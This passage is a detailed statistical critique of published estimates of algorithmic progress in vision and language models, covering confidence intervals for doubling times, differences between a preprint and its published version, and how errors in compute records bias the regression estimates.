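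von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, show that the method amounts to a simple drawing. Plot the year coefficient along the horizontal axis and the compute coefficient up the vertical axis, and draw an ellipse around the estimates to represent their joint uncertainty. Then draw the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. Their slopes, multiplied by ln 2, are the limits of the doubling time in years. The further the ellipse extends towards the vertical axis, the steeper the upper line becomes. If it reaches the axis, a year coefficient of zero is compatible with the data, and the doubling time has no upper limit.

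For example, the data term's coefficients give a doubling time of ln 2 × 0.063/0.019 = 2.3 years, or 28 months, for the efficiency with which algorithms use data. But the yearly coefficient, 0.019, is smaller than its standard error, 0.034. If the errors are uncorrelated, Fieller's method rules out doubling times below about 5 months but allows every longer one. It also allows negative values, which mean that algorithms became worse at using data, as long as efficiency did not halve faster than every 10 months. These two separate ranges of doubling times correspond to a single range of growth rates, from −1.2 to 2.2 doublings a year.

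Franz defends infinite intervals by citing a theorem that any method which always gives finite limits for a ratio can fall short of its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. The theorem applies to the ordinary bootstrap and to the delta method, which replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation and so always gives a symmetric interval. The bootstrap is still the better of the two when the denominator is close to zero. In simulations, *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) found that the simple percentile bootstrap reached its stated confidence level with smaller samples than the delta method.

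The published coefficients and standard errors are enough to compare the methods:

| Method | 95% interval for the doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| Published bootstrap | 3.6 to 25.4 |
| Published bootstrap of the yearly rate, converted | 3.9 to 33.8 |
| Delta method, uncorrelated errors | 1.6 to 14.5 |
| Fieller, errors correlated at +0.5 | 4.1 to 15.5 |
| Fieller, uncorrelated errors | 3.1 to 20.1 |
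| Fieller, errors correlated at −0.5 | 2.6 to 24.4 |
| Fieller, uncorrelated, larger error in the year coefficient | 2.9 to 47 |

The last row uses a standard error of 0.067 for the year coefficient, the value implied by its published lower limit of 0.028 if the distribution is normal. Excluding the delta method, the fast end stays between about 2.5 and 4 months, while the slow end ranges from 15 to 47 months. The published interval is reasonable, but its upper limit of 25 months is much less certain than reporting it to two decimal places suggests.

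### Trouble in the fit

The standard errors in these calculations are doubtful. Erdil and Besiroglu fit the equation by searching for the coefficients that make the observed accuracies most likely. They found several optima, sets of coefficients that were far apart but fitted about equally well. The usual formula for standard errors uses only the curvature around one optimum, so it doesn't show whether others exist.

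They therefore turned to the bootstrap, but it has difficulties too. In 2% to 5% of the draws, depending on the exact model, the estimates landed at one of the other optima, which greatly inflated the standard errors. That is about enough draws to determine where a limit of a 95% interval falls. The resulting distributions are skewed and have more than one peak. The interval for α₁, for instance, extends 0.3 below the estimate and 1.0 above it.

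It is also unclear whether the coefficient intervals are 90% or 95% intervals, because the paper labels them 95% in the table header and 90% in the text. They evidently come from the bootstrap, since 1.96 standard errors on either side of the year coefficient would give an interval from 0.071 to 0.247, and the reported lower limit is 0.028. If they are 90% intervals, about 5% of bootstrap draws had a year coefficient below 0.028, and the lower limit of the 95% interval would be lower still. The paper consistently labels the doubling-time interval 95%.

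Without further restrictions, about 5% of the bootstrap draws gave unrealistic values for the data coefficients. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added priors that penalise coefficients for moving away from zero. They chose the strength of the penalty by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well a fit to the rest predicted it. For the year, compute and data coefficients, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.3, about twice the fitted year and compute coefficients, so it shrinks those two only slightly. A simpler equation would have relied less on priors, but they thought a realistic one had to let algorithms improve the use of both compute and data.

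The researchers would have preferred to estimate a separate level of efficiency for each year, but most of their models come from the later years, so the yearly estimates would have varied too much to be useful. The single rate of about 9 months is therefore an average over the period, weighted toward the years with more models.

### Nine months against sixteen

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their doubling time is shorter than the 16 months of Hernandez and Brown. One is that Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's low accuracy as their threshold, but Erdil and Besiroglu's table of halving times does little to support this explanation. The table very probably comes from their fitted equation, so it is not independent evidence about thresholds. With AlexNet's number of images and the year set to 2017, the published coefficients reproduce the table's halving times for 60% to 84% accuracy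 to within a tenth of a month. If the equation is right, re-training networks to AlexNet's accuracy should have given about 8 months rather than 16. If it is wrong at low accuracies, the threshold might still explain the gap, but the regression's estimate would then be in question.

Their other reason is modern software, chiefly faster libraries for running neural networks on graphics chips. But these libraries mainly carry out the same operations in less time, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so their measure leaves out gains from better use of the chips, as they note. The regression also counts operations for most models, so it should miss these gains too, except possibly for models whose compute was estimated from training time and an assumed rate of chip use. Better starting values for the re-trained AlexNet are a more plausible source of bias because they can reduce the number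 of operations, but nobody has measured their effect.

The two studies also include different models, which might affect their estimates. The re-training series ends with EfficientNet, a product of automated search that the regression excludes. Dropping EfficientNet from the series hardly changes the result, since the 25-fold saving up to ShuffleNet v2 in 2018 implies a doubling time of about 15.5 months.

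Scale is a better candidate explanation. Erdil and Besiroglu note that some algorithms help only in large models. They cite an experiment by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a miniature Vision Transformer, a type of network that does very well at large scale, performed poorly with the compute of a 1989 network. Re-training to AlexNet's accuracy measures reductions in compute at a small scale, while the regression includes much larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that when gains depend on scale, the measured rate depends on the reference model, and the choice of reference algorithm can make progress look unlimited or absent. Its evidence comes from language models, so this remains a hypothesis for vision. Hernandez and Brown found a similar doubling time at ResNet-50's accuracy, which is some evidence against the hypothesis, although ResNet-50 is also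 small by later standards.

Sampling error alone could account for the whole gap. The regression's interval includes 16 months under every method in the table above except the delta method and Fieller's method with errors correlated at +0.5. The latter interval ends just short, at 15.5 months. In growth rates, the difference between 8 and 16 months is about 0.75 doublings a year, while the published interval is 2.9 doublings a year wide.

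A third estimate, a doubling time of about 11 months, lies between the other two. Thompson and colleagues added a time trend to their own ImageNet regression and found that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. They give no interval. They also measured the compute for a single pass through the network instead of the whole training run. If later developers trained their networks for more passes, the extra compute would appear in the time trend as algorithmic progress and make the estimated doubling time too short. The 9-month estimate comes from an extension of the same dataset, so the agreement between the two regressions adds little evidence against 16 months.

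## Regression on published language models, and why its interval widened

Ho and colleagues applied the vision regression's approach to language models, with a sample nearly twice as large. Their interval was 5 to 14 months in the preprint and 2 to 22 months in the published version. It widened partly because they corrected their data and partly because the new headline figure pools many equations.

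### The data and the equation

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 language models from 226 papers. About 231 of these, dating from 2012 to 2023, had all the information the regression needs: a publication date, the number of parameters (the values a network learns during training), the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a score on one of three standard collections of text (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank). The researchers themselves scored 25 of the models.

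The score is perplexity, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. The regression predicts the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 3.0 in this example.

The regression excludes models that look up stored text, compressed models, models designed by automated search and models trained to imitate larger ones, because these probably respond differently to added resources. It also includes at most three models per paper. That limit removed about 50 models according to the main text, but about 35 according to an appendix. It is unclear whether the total of 231 models is from before or after this cut.

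The equation adds two terms, one for the limited size of the network and one for the limited amount of text:

L = A × e^(−α_year × t) / N^α_param + B × e^(−β_year × t) / D^β_data

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training text, and t the number of years since a reference date. A and B take different values for each of the three collections. Without the dependence on t, this is the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law minus its constant for the loss that no model can avoid. Ho and colleagues dropped this constant from their main equation because they could not estimate it well from their data.

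| Coefficient | What it measures | Preprint | Published | Published 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α_param | Effect of more parameters | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.058 to 0.102 |
| α_year | Yearly improvement in the use of parameters | 0.004 | −0.001 | −0.032 to 0.017 |
| β_data | Effect of more text | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.020 to 0.050 |
| β_year | Yearly improvement in the use of text | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.017 to 0.082 |

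One year of better algorithms divides the second term by e^β_year. Multiplying the amount of text by e^(β_year/β_data) would have the same effect, so β_year/β_data is the yearly growth in "effective data" in natural logarithms. In the same way, α_year/α_param is the growth in effective parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so multiplying N by one factor and D by another multiplies compute by both, and the two growth rates add up. With the published coefficients:

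−0.001/0.083 + 0.038/0.030 = −0.01 + 1.27 ≈ 1.25 a year

At this rate, the compute needed falls 3.5-fold each year, and the doubling time is ln 2/1.25 = 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. The paper reports 6.1 months because it uses the median of 100 bootstrap draws. As a check, Ho and colleagues calculated how long algorithms take to lower the loss as much as doubling compute would, with the compute split optimally between parameters and text. This also gave 6.1 months.

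The comparison of equations below shows that the data are too weak to support a literal reading of the coefficients, which would attribute all the progress to better use of text and none to better use of parameters. The equation also can't distinguish better algorithms from better text, since cleaner training data would raise β_year too.

### From the preprint to the published version

Both versions contain two estimates. One comes from a single preferred equation, and the other pools the bootstrap draws of several equations.

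| Estimate | Version | Median (months) | 95% interval (months) | 95% interval (doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | Preprint | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 0.8 to 2.7 |
| Preferred equation | Published | 6.1 | 2.4 to 14.8 | 0.8 to 5.0 |
| Pooled equations | Preprint | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Pooled equations | Published | 7.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 | 0.5 to 13.3 |

Ho and colleagues attribute the changes to fixing errors they found in a second review of the dataset and to changing how they pool the equations. They do not describe the errors.

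The estimate from the preferred equation can only have changed because the data were corrected. The coefficients suggest that the shift comes almost entirely from β_data, which fell from 0.040 to 0.030. Using 0.040 in the published calculation gives 8.9 months, close to the preprint's result. The drop is only one standard error, but β_data is a small number in a denominator, so the doubling time is as sensitive to it as the vision estimate is to its year coefficient. Varying β_data alone across its 90% interval changes the doubling time from 4.4 to 11.1 months.

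Ho and colleagues point out that the new results are well within the uncertainty they originally reported, which is true of the medians. But the fast end of the preferred equation's interval moved from 4.5 to 2.4 months, and the interval in growth rates is now more than twice as wide, changes that a bootstrap of the uncorrected table could not have revealed.

The second cause was a change in which equations were pooled. As in the vision study, a penalty pulls each equation's coefficients towards zero, and the researchers tried six strengths of it. In the preprint, they pooled the ten best combinations of equation and strength. By the preprint's table of prediction errors, the ten best combinations among its 15 main equations include only five different equations, so the pool was less varied than its size implies. For the published version, they took each equation once, at its best strength,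 which brought in more than a dozen equations. This change, together with any effect of the corrected data, raised the slow end of the interval from 17.6 to 24.6 months.

The headline interval widened for one more reason. The preprint's abstract quotes the preferred equation (4.5 to 14.3 months), while the published abstract quotes the pool. The change in width, from about 10 months to about 21, breaks down as follows:

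| Change | Effect on the width (months) |
|---|---|
| Quoting the pool instead of the preferred equation | +6.3 |
| Correcting the data and pooling distinct equations | +7.6 |
| Quoting a 90% interval instead of a 95% one | −2.9 |

So much of the extra width was already in the preprint, though not in its abstract. Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, still gives the preprint's interval of 5 to 14 months in its online summary of the study.

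The published paper also labels its new headline interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months inconsistently, as a 95% interval in the results section but a 90% interval in the abstract and an appendix. The 90% label is almost certainly right, because a footnote gives a wider range for the same pool, 0.9 to 24.6 months. The footnote appears to report 95% intervals, since its range for the preferred equation matches that equation's 95% interval.

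### Choosing between equations

Nobody knows the right equation for relating loss to parameters, text and time. Ho and colleagues tried 15 main equations, each with six penalty strengths, for a total of 90 combinations. The equations differ in whether algorithms improve the use of parameters, text or both, and in which coefficients may vary between the three text collections. One equation lets the effect of scale differ between transformers and other networks, and two others let it change over time.

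They compared the combinations by cross-validation, predicting each model's loss from a fit to all the others and averaging the squared errors. The table shows the lowest average error for some of the equations, including two fitted only for comparison.

| Equation | Error in the preprint | Error in the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rate of progress for each text collection | 0.048 | 0.042 |
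| Separate effects of scale for transformers | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| Progress only in the use of parameters | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| Progress only in the use of text | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Preferred equation (progress in both) | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Total compute only (for comparison) | 0.720 | 0.055 |
| No algorithmic progress (for comparison) | 0.063 | 0.063 |

The equations with algorithmic progress predict better than the one without it, so the data provide evidence of some progress. The data provide much less evidence about its form, since an equation in which algorithms improve only the use of parameters predicts about as well as one in which they improve only the use of text.

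The division of the yearly gains between the text and parameter terms affects the doubling time because the two terms have different scale coefficients. In the published fit, the year coefficients sum to about 0.037. If all of that belongs to the text term, the growth rate is 0.037/0.030, or a doubling every 6.7 months. If it all belongs to the parameter term, the rate is 0.037/0.083, or a doubling every 19 months. This exaggerates the problem somewhat, since a real refit would also change α_param and β_data. But it shows how two equations can predict the loss equally well and still give different rates of progress, a difference that cross-validation can't detect because it tests only the predictions.

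The predictions are also fairly imprecise. An average squared error of 0.047 means a typical prediction is off by about 0.22 in loss. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, which is about 0.1 in loss. The typical error equals about two years of progress, compared with about one year in the vision regression. The error for a new model may be larger, because when one model is left out, others from the same paper usually stay in the data.

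The preferred equation had almost the lowest error of the 15 in the preprint, but in the published version ten of the others have a lower error at their best penalty strength. Ho and colleagues kept it because they consider its error essentially as good as the best (about 0.048 against 0.042 at the strength they used), and because it has fewer coefficients and gives a single rate. The paper gives no standard errors for the cross-validation results, so it is hard to judge whether the gap is real. The best equation allows a different rate of progress on each text collection, so if its advantage is real, there might not be a single rate even within language.

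These problems justify pooling. Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary that different ways of modeling algorithmic progress give different predictions, and it expects little improvement without more and better data. The pooled range is still not a confidence interval in the usual sense. It gives every equation the same weight regardless of fit, and it is not guaranteed to cover the true value in 90% or 95% of repeated samples. Adding another poor equation could widen the range, and adding near copies of the preferred one would narrow it.

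### Counting text and allowing for shared papers

Ho and colleagues also re-estimated the preferred equation under other assumptions. The table gives the median doubling time in months for each, with the interval in brackets. The preprint's intervals are all 95% intervals.

| Variant | Preprint | Published | Published level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 95% |
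| Added term for vocabulary size | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) | 90% |
| Added constant for unavoidable loss | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) | 90% |
| Correlation between models from the same paper | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) | 90% |
| Tokens seen, models with unknown passes dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) | 95% |
| Tokens seen, unknown passes set to one | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) | 95% |
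| Tokens seen with diminishing returns, unknown dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) | 95% |
| Tokens seen with diminishing returns, unknown set to one | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) | 95% |

The last four rows concern the meaning of D. In the preferred equation, D is the size of the training text, regardless of how many times the model passed over it. But in the approximation that compute is 6 × N × D, D must be the number of tokens processed. If a model passes over its text 100 times, the preferred equation understates its compute 100-fold. Some papers in the dataset report between 100 and 1,000 passes.

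Counting tokens seen corrects the compute figure but overstates the value of repeated text, which teaches a model less than new text. Ho and colleagues cite work in which the benefit of repetition dropped significantly after about four passes through the data, so they included versions with diminishing returns. Around 100 models had no reported number of passes, so the researchers had to either drop these models or assume a single pass.

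In the preprint, assuming a single pass over the training data gave an unremarkable estimate of 9.1 months, and the authors concluded that their results were robust to the definition of training data. With the corrected data, the same calculation gives 1.7 months, with an interval that extends to negative values. The authors now call these estimates highly noisy and suggest that assuming one pass may have been a poor choice. They also argue against using plain "tokens seen" as a measure, because it ignores diminishing returns. These are good reasons to distrust this variant, but it is still worrying that fixing errors in the table made its estimate useless.

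The correlation variant accounts for models from the same paper, which often share methods, test procedures and mistakes, and so provide less information than the same number of independent models. Ho and colleagues used all the models from each paper (one contributed 14) instead of keeping three, estimated how strongly their prediction errors correlate, and resampled whole papers in the bootstrap. The correlation was about 0.45, which they describe as not very strong. For estimating an average, though, three models with this correlation provide only about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. The 90% interval for the doubling time is 1.5 to 9.9 months, similar in width to the preferred equation's 3.3 to 11.3. Expressed as a growth rate, it is much wider, at 1.2 to 8.0 doublings a year compared with 1.1 to 3.6.

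The variant with unavoidable loss gives little indication of how a realistic value for that loss would affect the results. The fit put the loss at zero for WikiText-103 and below zero for WikiText-2, although a loss can never be negative, so the variant is nearly the same equation as before.

### The equation with compute alone

The most direct way to estimate compute savings is to replace parameters and text with total training compute. Ho and colleagues tried this and got doubling times of 1 to 5 months, but they reject the result for several reasons.

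The equation ignores how parameters and training text depend on each other. It predicts the same performance for a model with a single parameter trained on 10^24 tokens as for a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens. No one trains models that lopsided, but the ratio of tokens to parameters ranges over about five orders of magnitude across the models in the dataset.

Another possible explanation for the short doubling time is that the equation has the wrong form. If parameters and text each limit performance separately, combining them in one compute term produces a very small coefficient for compute, here 0.004 with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.012. This coefficient measures how much performance improves with more compute. When it is tiny, even a modest yearly improvement looks equivalent to an enormous increase in compute, so the estimated doubling time becomes very short.

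They also argue that this equation predicts far worse than any other. That was true in the preprint, where its error was 0.72, about 15 times that of the preferred equation. The published text repeats the claim, but the error in the published table is only 0.055. This is worse than all 15 main equations at their best penalty strengths, but better than the equations without algorithmic progress. The objections to the equation's form are convincing without this claim, but the data no longer rule the equation out as clearly as they seemed to.

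The vision regression also has a single term for total compute, plus a separate term for the number of images. Part of any difference between the vision and language estimates could therefore come from how the two equations represent compute.

### What a negative doubling time means

As in the example with five invented models, some bootstrap draws give a negative growth rate, which would mean algorithms had been getting worse. A doubling time of −7.3 months is a growth rate of −1.6 doublings a year.

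Intervals that run from a negative to a positive doubling time are easy to misread. Suppose five draws give growth rates of −0.5, 0.8, 1, 2 and 6 doublings a year. The corresponding doubling times are −24, 15, 12, 6 and 2 months. Sorted, they are −24, 2, 6, 12 and 15. Dropping the lowest and highest doubling times leaves 2 to 12 months, or 1 to 6 doublings a year. This removes the two growth rates closest to zero and keeps the most extreme one. Dropping the lowest and highest growth rates instead leaves 0.8 to 2 doublings a year.

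The same thing happens with the published interval of −7.3 to 20.2 months. Converted literally, it covers growth rates below −1.6 and above 0.6 doublings a year and omits everything in between, including zero. The median of 1.7 months is no more helpful, because it means half the draws had either a negative rate or a rate above 7 doublings a year.

The interval is best read in growth rates, as a single range that includes zero. Ho and colleagues read it this way and conclude that this variant shows no statistically significant improvement in compute efficiency. The draws are too scattered to establish even the direction of change, so the result does not mean that progress was close to zero.

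### Weak evidence for the separate year effects

The preferred equation has a related problem. Its two coefficients on year are negatively correlated across the bootstrap draws, so neither is well determined on its own, but their sum is more stable. The sum was positive in 94.9% of 1,000 draws and negative in the other 5.1%. An ordinary 90% interval cuts off only 5% of the draws at each end, so it would just include zero.

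This seems to conflict with the interval for the doubling time, 2.4 to 14.8 months, which is entirely positive. The two are compatible because the growth rate divides each year coefficient by the corresponding effect of scale before adding them. At the published values, this gives the text coefficient almost three times as much weight as the parameter coefficient. For example, year coefficients of −0.05 for parameters and 0.04 for text have a negative sum but give a growth rate of +0.7 in natural logarithms. The overall rate is better supported than the sum suggests, but only if the equation assigns the right weights to text and parameters.

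As in vision, algorithms improved at the same time as training runs grew, and data are sparse before 2017. Few models would therefore allow a clean comparison even without the selection bias that Whitfill describes.

### Leaving out the transformer

About 103 of the models are transformers, and the other 127 are mostly older recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. When Ho and colleagues fitted only the non-transformers, the 90% interval for the doubling time was −11.7 to 8.0 months. This corresponds to growth rates below −1.0 or above 1.5 doublings a year, so the sign is undetermined here too. The preprint gave a median of 8.8 months for the same group, with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months.

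They attribute the noise to having only about half as much data, which is probably right. Because of that noise, it is unclear how much of the measured trend is steady improvement and how much is the arrival of one design.

The transformer's contribution was estimated by adding a term that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same percentage. The estimated reduction was 5.4%, with a 90% interval of 3.8% to 6.9%. Because loss falls slowly with compute, achieving the same reduction at the scale of the largest recent models would take 9.6 times as much compute, with an interval of 4.3 to 34.5 times. By this estimate, the transformer accounts for about 23% of all the gains over nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Three of the other equations gave notably larger contributions.

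A trend that depended mainly on the transformer should have slowed afterwards. To test this, they let the rate change at the start of a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. The median rate was faster in the later period every time, by a large margin for 2017 and usually a small one for the other years. This is some evidence against a slowdown, but they note that the test has little statistical power.

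### The 22,000-fold gain

At a doubling time of 7.5 months, nine years of progress amount to 14.4 doublings. This is the source of Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Because the growth compounds, the uncertainty in the rate becomes enormous:

| Doubling time (months) | Where it comes from | Gain over nine years |
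|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | Slow end of the pool's 90% interval | 28-fold |
| 11.3 | Slow end of the preferred equation's 90% interval | 750-fold |
| 7.5 | Median of the pool | 22,000-fold |
| 6.1 | Median of the preferred equation | 210,000-fold |
| 3.3 | Fast end of the preferred equation's 90% interval | 7 billion-fold |
| 1.7 | Fast end of the pool's 90% interval | 10^19-fold |

The two medians, which differ by less than a month and a half, already disagree tenfold. The last two rows are absurd.

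The paper calls the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation and notes that its dataset contains no direct example of a saving that large, or even of 10,000-fold. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations, a 25,000-fold range. A direct example of the full saving would therefore need an early model near the top of that range and a recent model near the bottom with the same loss, but nobody was training language models at the top of that range in 2014.

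The absence of such examples is therefore weak evidence against the figure, but it means the figure depends entirely on the equation. The equation assumes that a year of progress reduces the compute needed by the same factor for small and large models. Ho and colleagues doubt this, because some older networks are more efficient than transformers at small scales and some recent ideas may help only large models. They find no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger one. Experiments that remove individual innovations have since tested the equation's assumption directly.

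### How robust is the central estimate?

Ho and colleagues think their main result holds despite these problems. They argue that a wide range of equations gives consistent estimates, and that accounting for vocabulary size, unavoidable loss or correlations within papers changes little. The estimate was also similar (5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6) when they used only the roughly 85% of models that were trained on a benchmark's training set but not its test set.

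Ho and colleagues also consider differences in how researchers measure perplexity. Some of these are large compared with the estimated progress of 10% a year. In one older network, switching from whole words to pieces of words reduced perplexity by about 30%. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in another model's training data cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, equal to three to four years of progress at the estimated rate. But changes like these happen once, or affect only some models. Ho and colleagues argue that average testing practice could not plausibly have changed enough every year to produce the whole trend. Changes in testing could still account for part of it.

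Context length, the amount of earlier text that a model can use for its predictions, is a more ambiguous case. Their rough calculations suggest that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from all algorithmic progress. One could treat this as a distortion of the measurement or as something that better algorithms made possible, and they lean towards the second view.

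Agreement between the variants is weaker evidence than it seems, because they use largely the same models and an error in the data can affect them all, as the correction did. Wide intervals can also overlap when their medians are far apart. Even without the compute-only equation, the published median doubling times range from 1.7 to 7.5 months, or from 7 to 1.6 doublings a year.

The results agree much better on how slow progress could have been. Among variants with a determinate sign, every interval ends before 24 months, the doubling time usually associated with Moore's law for computer hardware, except the pool's 95% interval, which ends at 24.6 months. The claim that language algorithms improved faster than hardware is therefore reasonably secure, but the results don't set a secure upper limit on how fast they improved.

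The only check that does not need the equation suggests a slower rate. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the perplexity of two earlier ones, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, and fitted a line to the later models' training compute in each case. This is the fixed-threshold method again, with only a handful of models per line. The doubling times were 11.7 and 16.6 months. Both are within the pool's 90% interval, which is why they count the check as support. But both are outside the preferred equation's 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, and the second is also outside its 95% interval. The preprint used three reference models and found 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months, so the result depends heavily on the choice of reference model. Ho and colleagues do not rely on this method for that reason, and because so few later models have known compute.

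Vision showed a similar gap, with a doubling time of 16 months from re-trained networks and 9 months from the regression. In both domains, the fixed-threshold estimates give doubling times roughly twice as long as the regression does. The evidence for language is thin, but the doubling time appears to depend more on the method than on whether the domain is vision or language.

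## Errors in compute records and in which models get published

The regressions may give faster rates than the fixed-threshold estimates partly because of errors in the compute figures. Researchers reconstruct most of these figures, and developers decide which models to train, publish and document. A bootstrap can't reveal errors from either source, because it resamples the same table.

### Reconstructing compute

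Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its database of models, illustrates both ways to reconstruct compute, from the hardware and from a count of operations. The developers of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, reported using about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI assumes a number format that gives the chip a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, and assumes that training used 30% of this speed. Over 2,500 chip-days, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 operations. Large training runs typically use 30–50% of peak speed, and at 50% the total would be 1.35 × 10^22.

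Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because counting requires no assumption about chip use. But the count depends on the method. For the larger version of the original Transformer, adding up the operations in each layer gives 7.0 × 10^18. The shortcut of multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (213 million) and the number of tokens (7.5 billion) gives 9.6 × 10^18. Nearly all of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables, which need almost no arithmetic.

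Compute records also differ because Epoch AI counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, while some papers count it as one. This may be why the two vision studies give different figures for AlexNet, 4.7 × 10^17 operations in the regression and 2.7 × 10^17 in the re-training study. A constant factor does not affect the doubling time, but mixing the conventions in one table introduces twofold errors.

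Epoch AI gives each record a confidence label. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90% intervals:

| Label | Typical basis | 90% range | Equivalent progress at an 8-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Reported figures, or a narrow assumption such as 30–50% chip use | 3 times either way | 13 months |
| Likely | Ambiguous details, such as an unknown number format | 10 times either way | 27 months |
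| Speculative | Mostly guesses about training time and hardware | 31 times either way | 40 months |

The label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests. The vision and language regressions treat all their figures as exact.

For some frontier models, developers disclose too little for either method. Epoch AI bases its GPT-4 estimate on second-hand reports and classes it as Speculative. There seems to be no current count of frontier models whose developers disclose nothing. When Epoch AI studied compute trends in China using January 2025 data, it had no estimates for 11 models of particular interest, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

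It filled these gaps by estimating compute from benchmark scores. The method fits a curve of score against compute for models with known compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model whose compute is unknown. These estimates are useless for measuring algorithmic progress, because if a developer reaches the same score with half the compute, the curve still gives the old amount. Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any analysis of benchmarks and compute.

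### Random errors make progress look faster

In the fixed-threshold method, random errors in recorded compute mostly add scatter, although choosing record-low figures favours models with understated compute. In a regression that uses compute to predict performance, however, these errors bias the estimated rate of progress.

A simple linear model shows why:

performance = b × (log compute) + a × (year)

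Let b be the gain from ten times more compute and a the gain from one year of better algorithms. The true rate of algorithmic progress is g = a/b, measured in orders of magnitude of compute per year. Average compute grows by k orders of magnitude per year, and models from the same year vary around this average. Let r be the fraction of the within-year variance in recorded compute that comes from real differences between models, with the rest being random recording error.

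The regression estimates b by comparing models from the same year. Some of the recorded differences between them are not real and have no effect on performance, so the estimate shrinks to r × b. But average performance still rises by a + b × k a year. Compute now accounts for only r × b × k of this rise, so the regression attributes the remaining a + (1 − r) × b × k to the year. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives:

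estimated rate = (g + (1 − r) × k) / r

The error raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, so progress looks faster on both counts.

Suppose the true rate is 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, a doubling time of 8.0 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude. If r is 0.9, the estimated rate is (0.45 + 0.1 × 0.6)/0.9 = 0.57, and the estimated doubling time is 6.4 months. The bootstrap interval would lie around 6.4 months, and adding models of the same quality would only narrow it around the wrong value.

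Nobody has measured r for either dataset, but Epoch AI's labels roughly indicate how large it could be. Suppose the recorded compute of models from the same year has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. This is plausible for language, where the spread over all years is about 1.7 orders of magnitude, part of which comes from the upward trend in compute.

| If every record were | r | Estimated doubling time (true value 8.0 months) |
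|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| Confident | 0.92 | 6.6 |
| Likely | 0.63 | 3.4 |
| Speculative | 0.18 | 0.7 |

Most models in the vision and language regressions come from research papers that describe the network, so the upper rows are probably more relevant to them.

This bias might explain much of the gap between the two methods. With the same compute growth, an r of about 0.82 would turn a true doubling time of 16 months, the fixed-threshold estimate for vision, into about 9 months, the regression estimate. Fairly ordinary recording errors could therefore produce the whole difference, though this doesn't show that 16 months is right.

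Assuming the same chip use for every model does less harm. If researchers assume 30% and actual use varies randomly around that figure, true compute scatters around the recorded values, and the estimated slope is still right on average. The formula above applies to the opposite case, in which recorded values scatter around the true values. A trend in chip use would cause some bias. If use rose steadily from 30% to 50% over ten years while researchers kept assuming 30%, true compute would have grown about 0.02 orders of magnitude a year faster than recorded compute. The regression would count this extra growth as algorithmic progress, but the estimated doubling time would fall only from 8.0 to about 7.7 months.

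The language regression uses parameters and text instead of compute, so errors about chips do not affect it. Parameter counts are often available, but Ho and colleagues filled some gaps by copying counts from earlier models that a paper appeared to follow, or by calculating them from layer sizes for older recurrent networks. If errors in the two inputs are independent and the inputs vary independently within a year, the formula applies separately to each, with its own r and growth rate. In practice, developers often increase both together. Errors in the amount of text can then cause the regression to attribute some of the effect of text to parameters as well as to the year, which makes the total bias harder to predict.

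### Compute and algorithms rose together

Ho and colleagues list among their study's limitations that compute grew while algorithms improved, a problem statisticians call collinearity. Suppose a laboratory trains one model a year, each with ten times the compute of the last, and the models score 50, 56, 62 and 68. The score rises by 6 points a year, and any split of those 6 points between compute and algorithms fits the data perfectly. Separating the two effects requires a model that departs from the trend, such as a fifth model trained in the third year with the first year's compute.

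| Points from ten times more compute | Points from a year of better algorithms | Doubling time (months) | Predicted score of the fifth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 18 | 52 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.2 | 54 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 56 |

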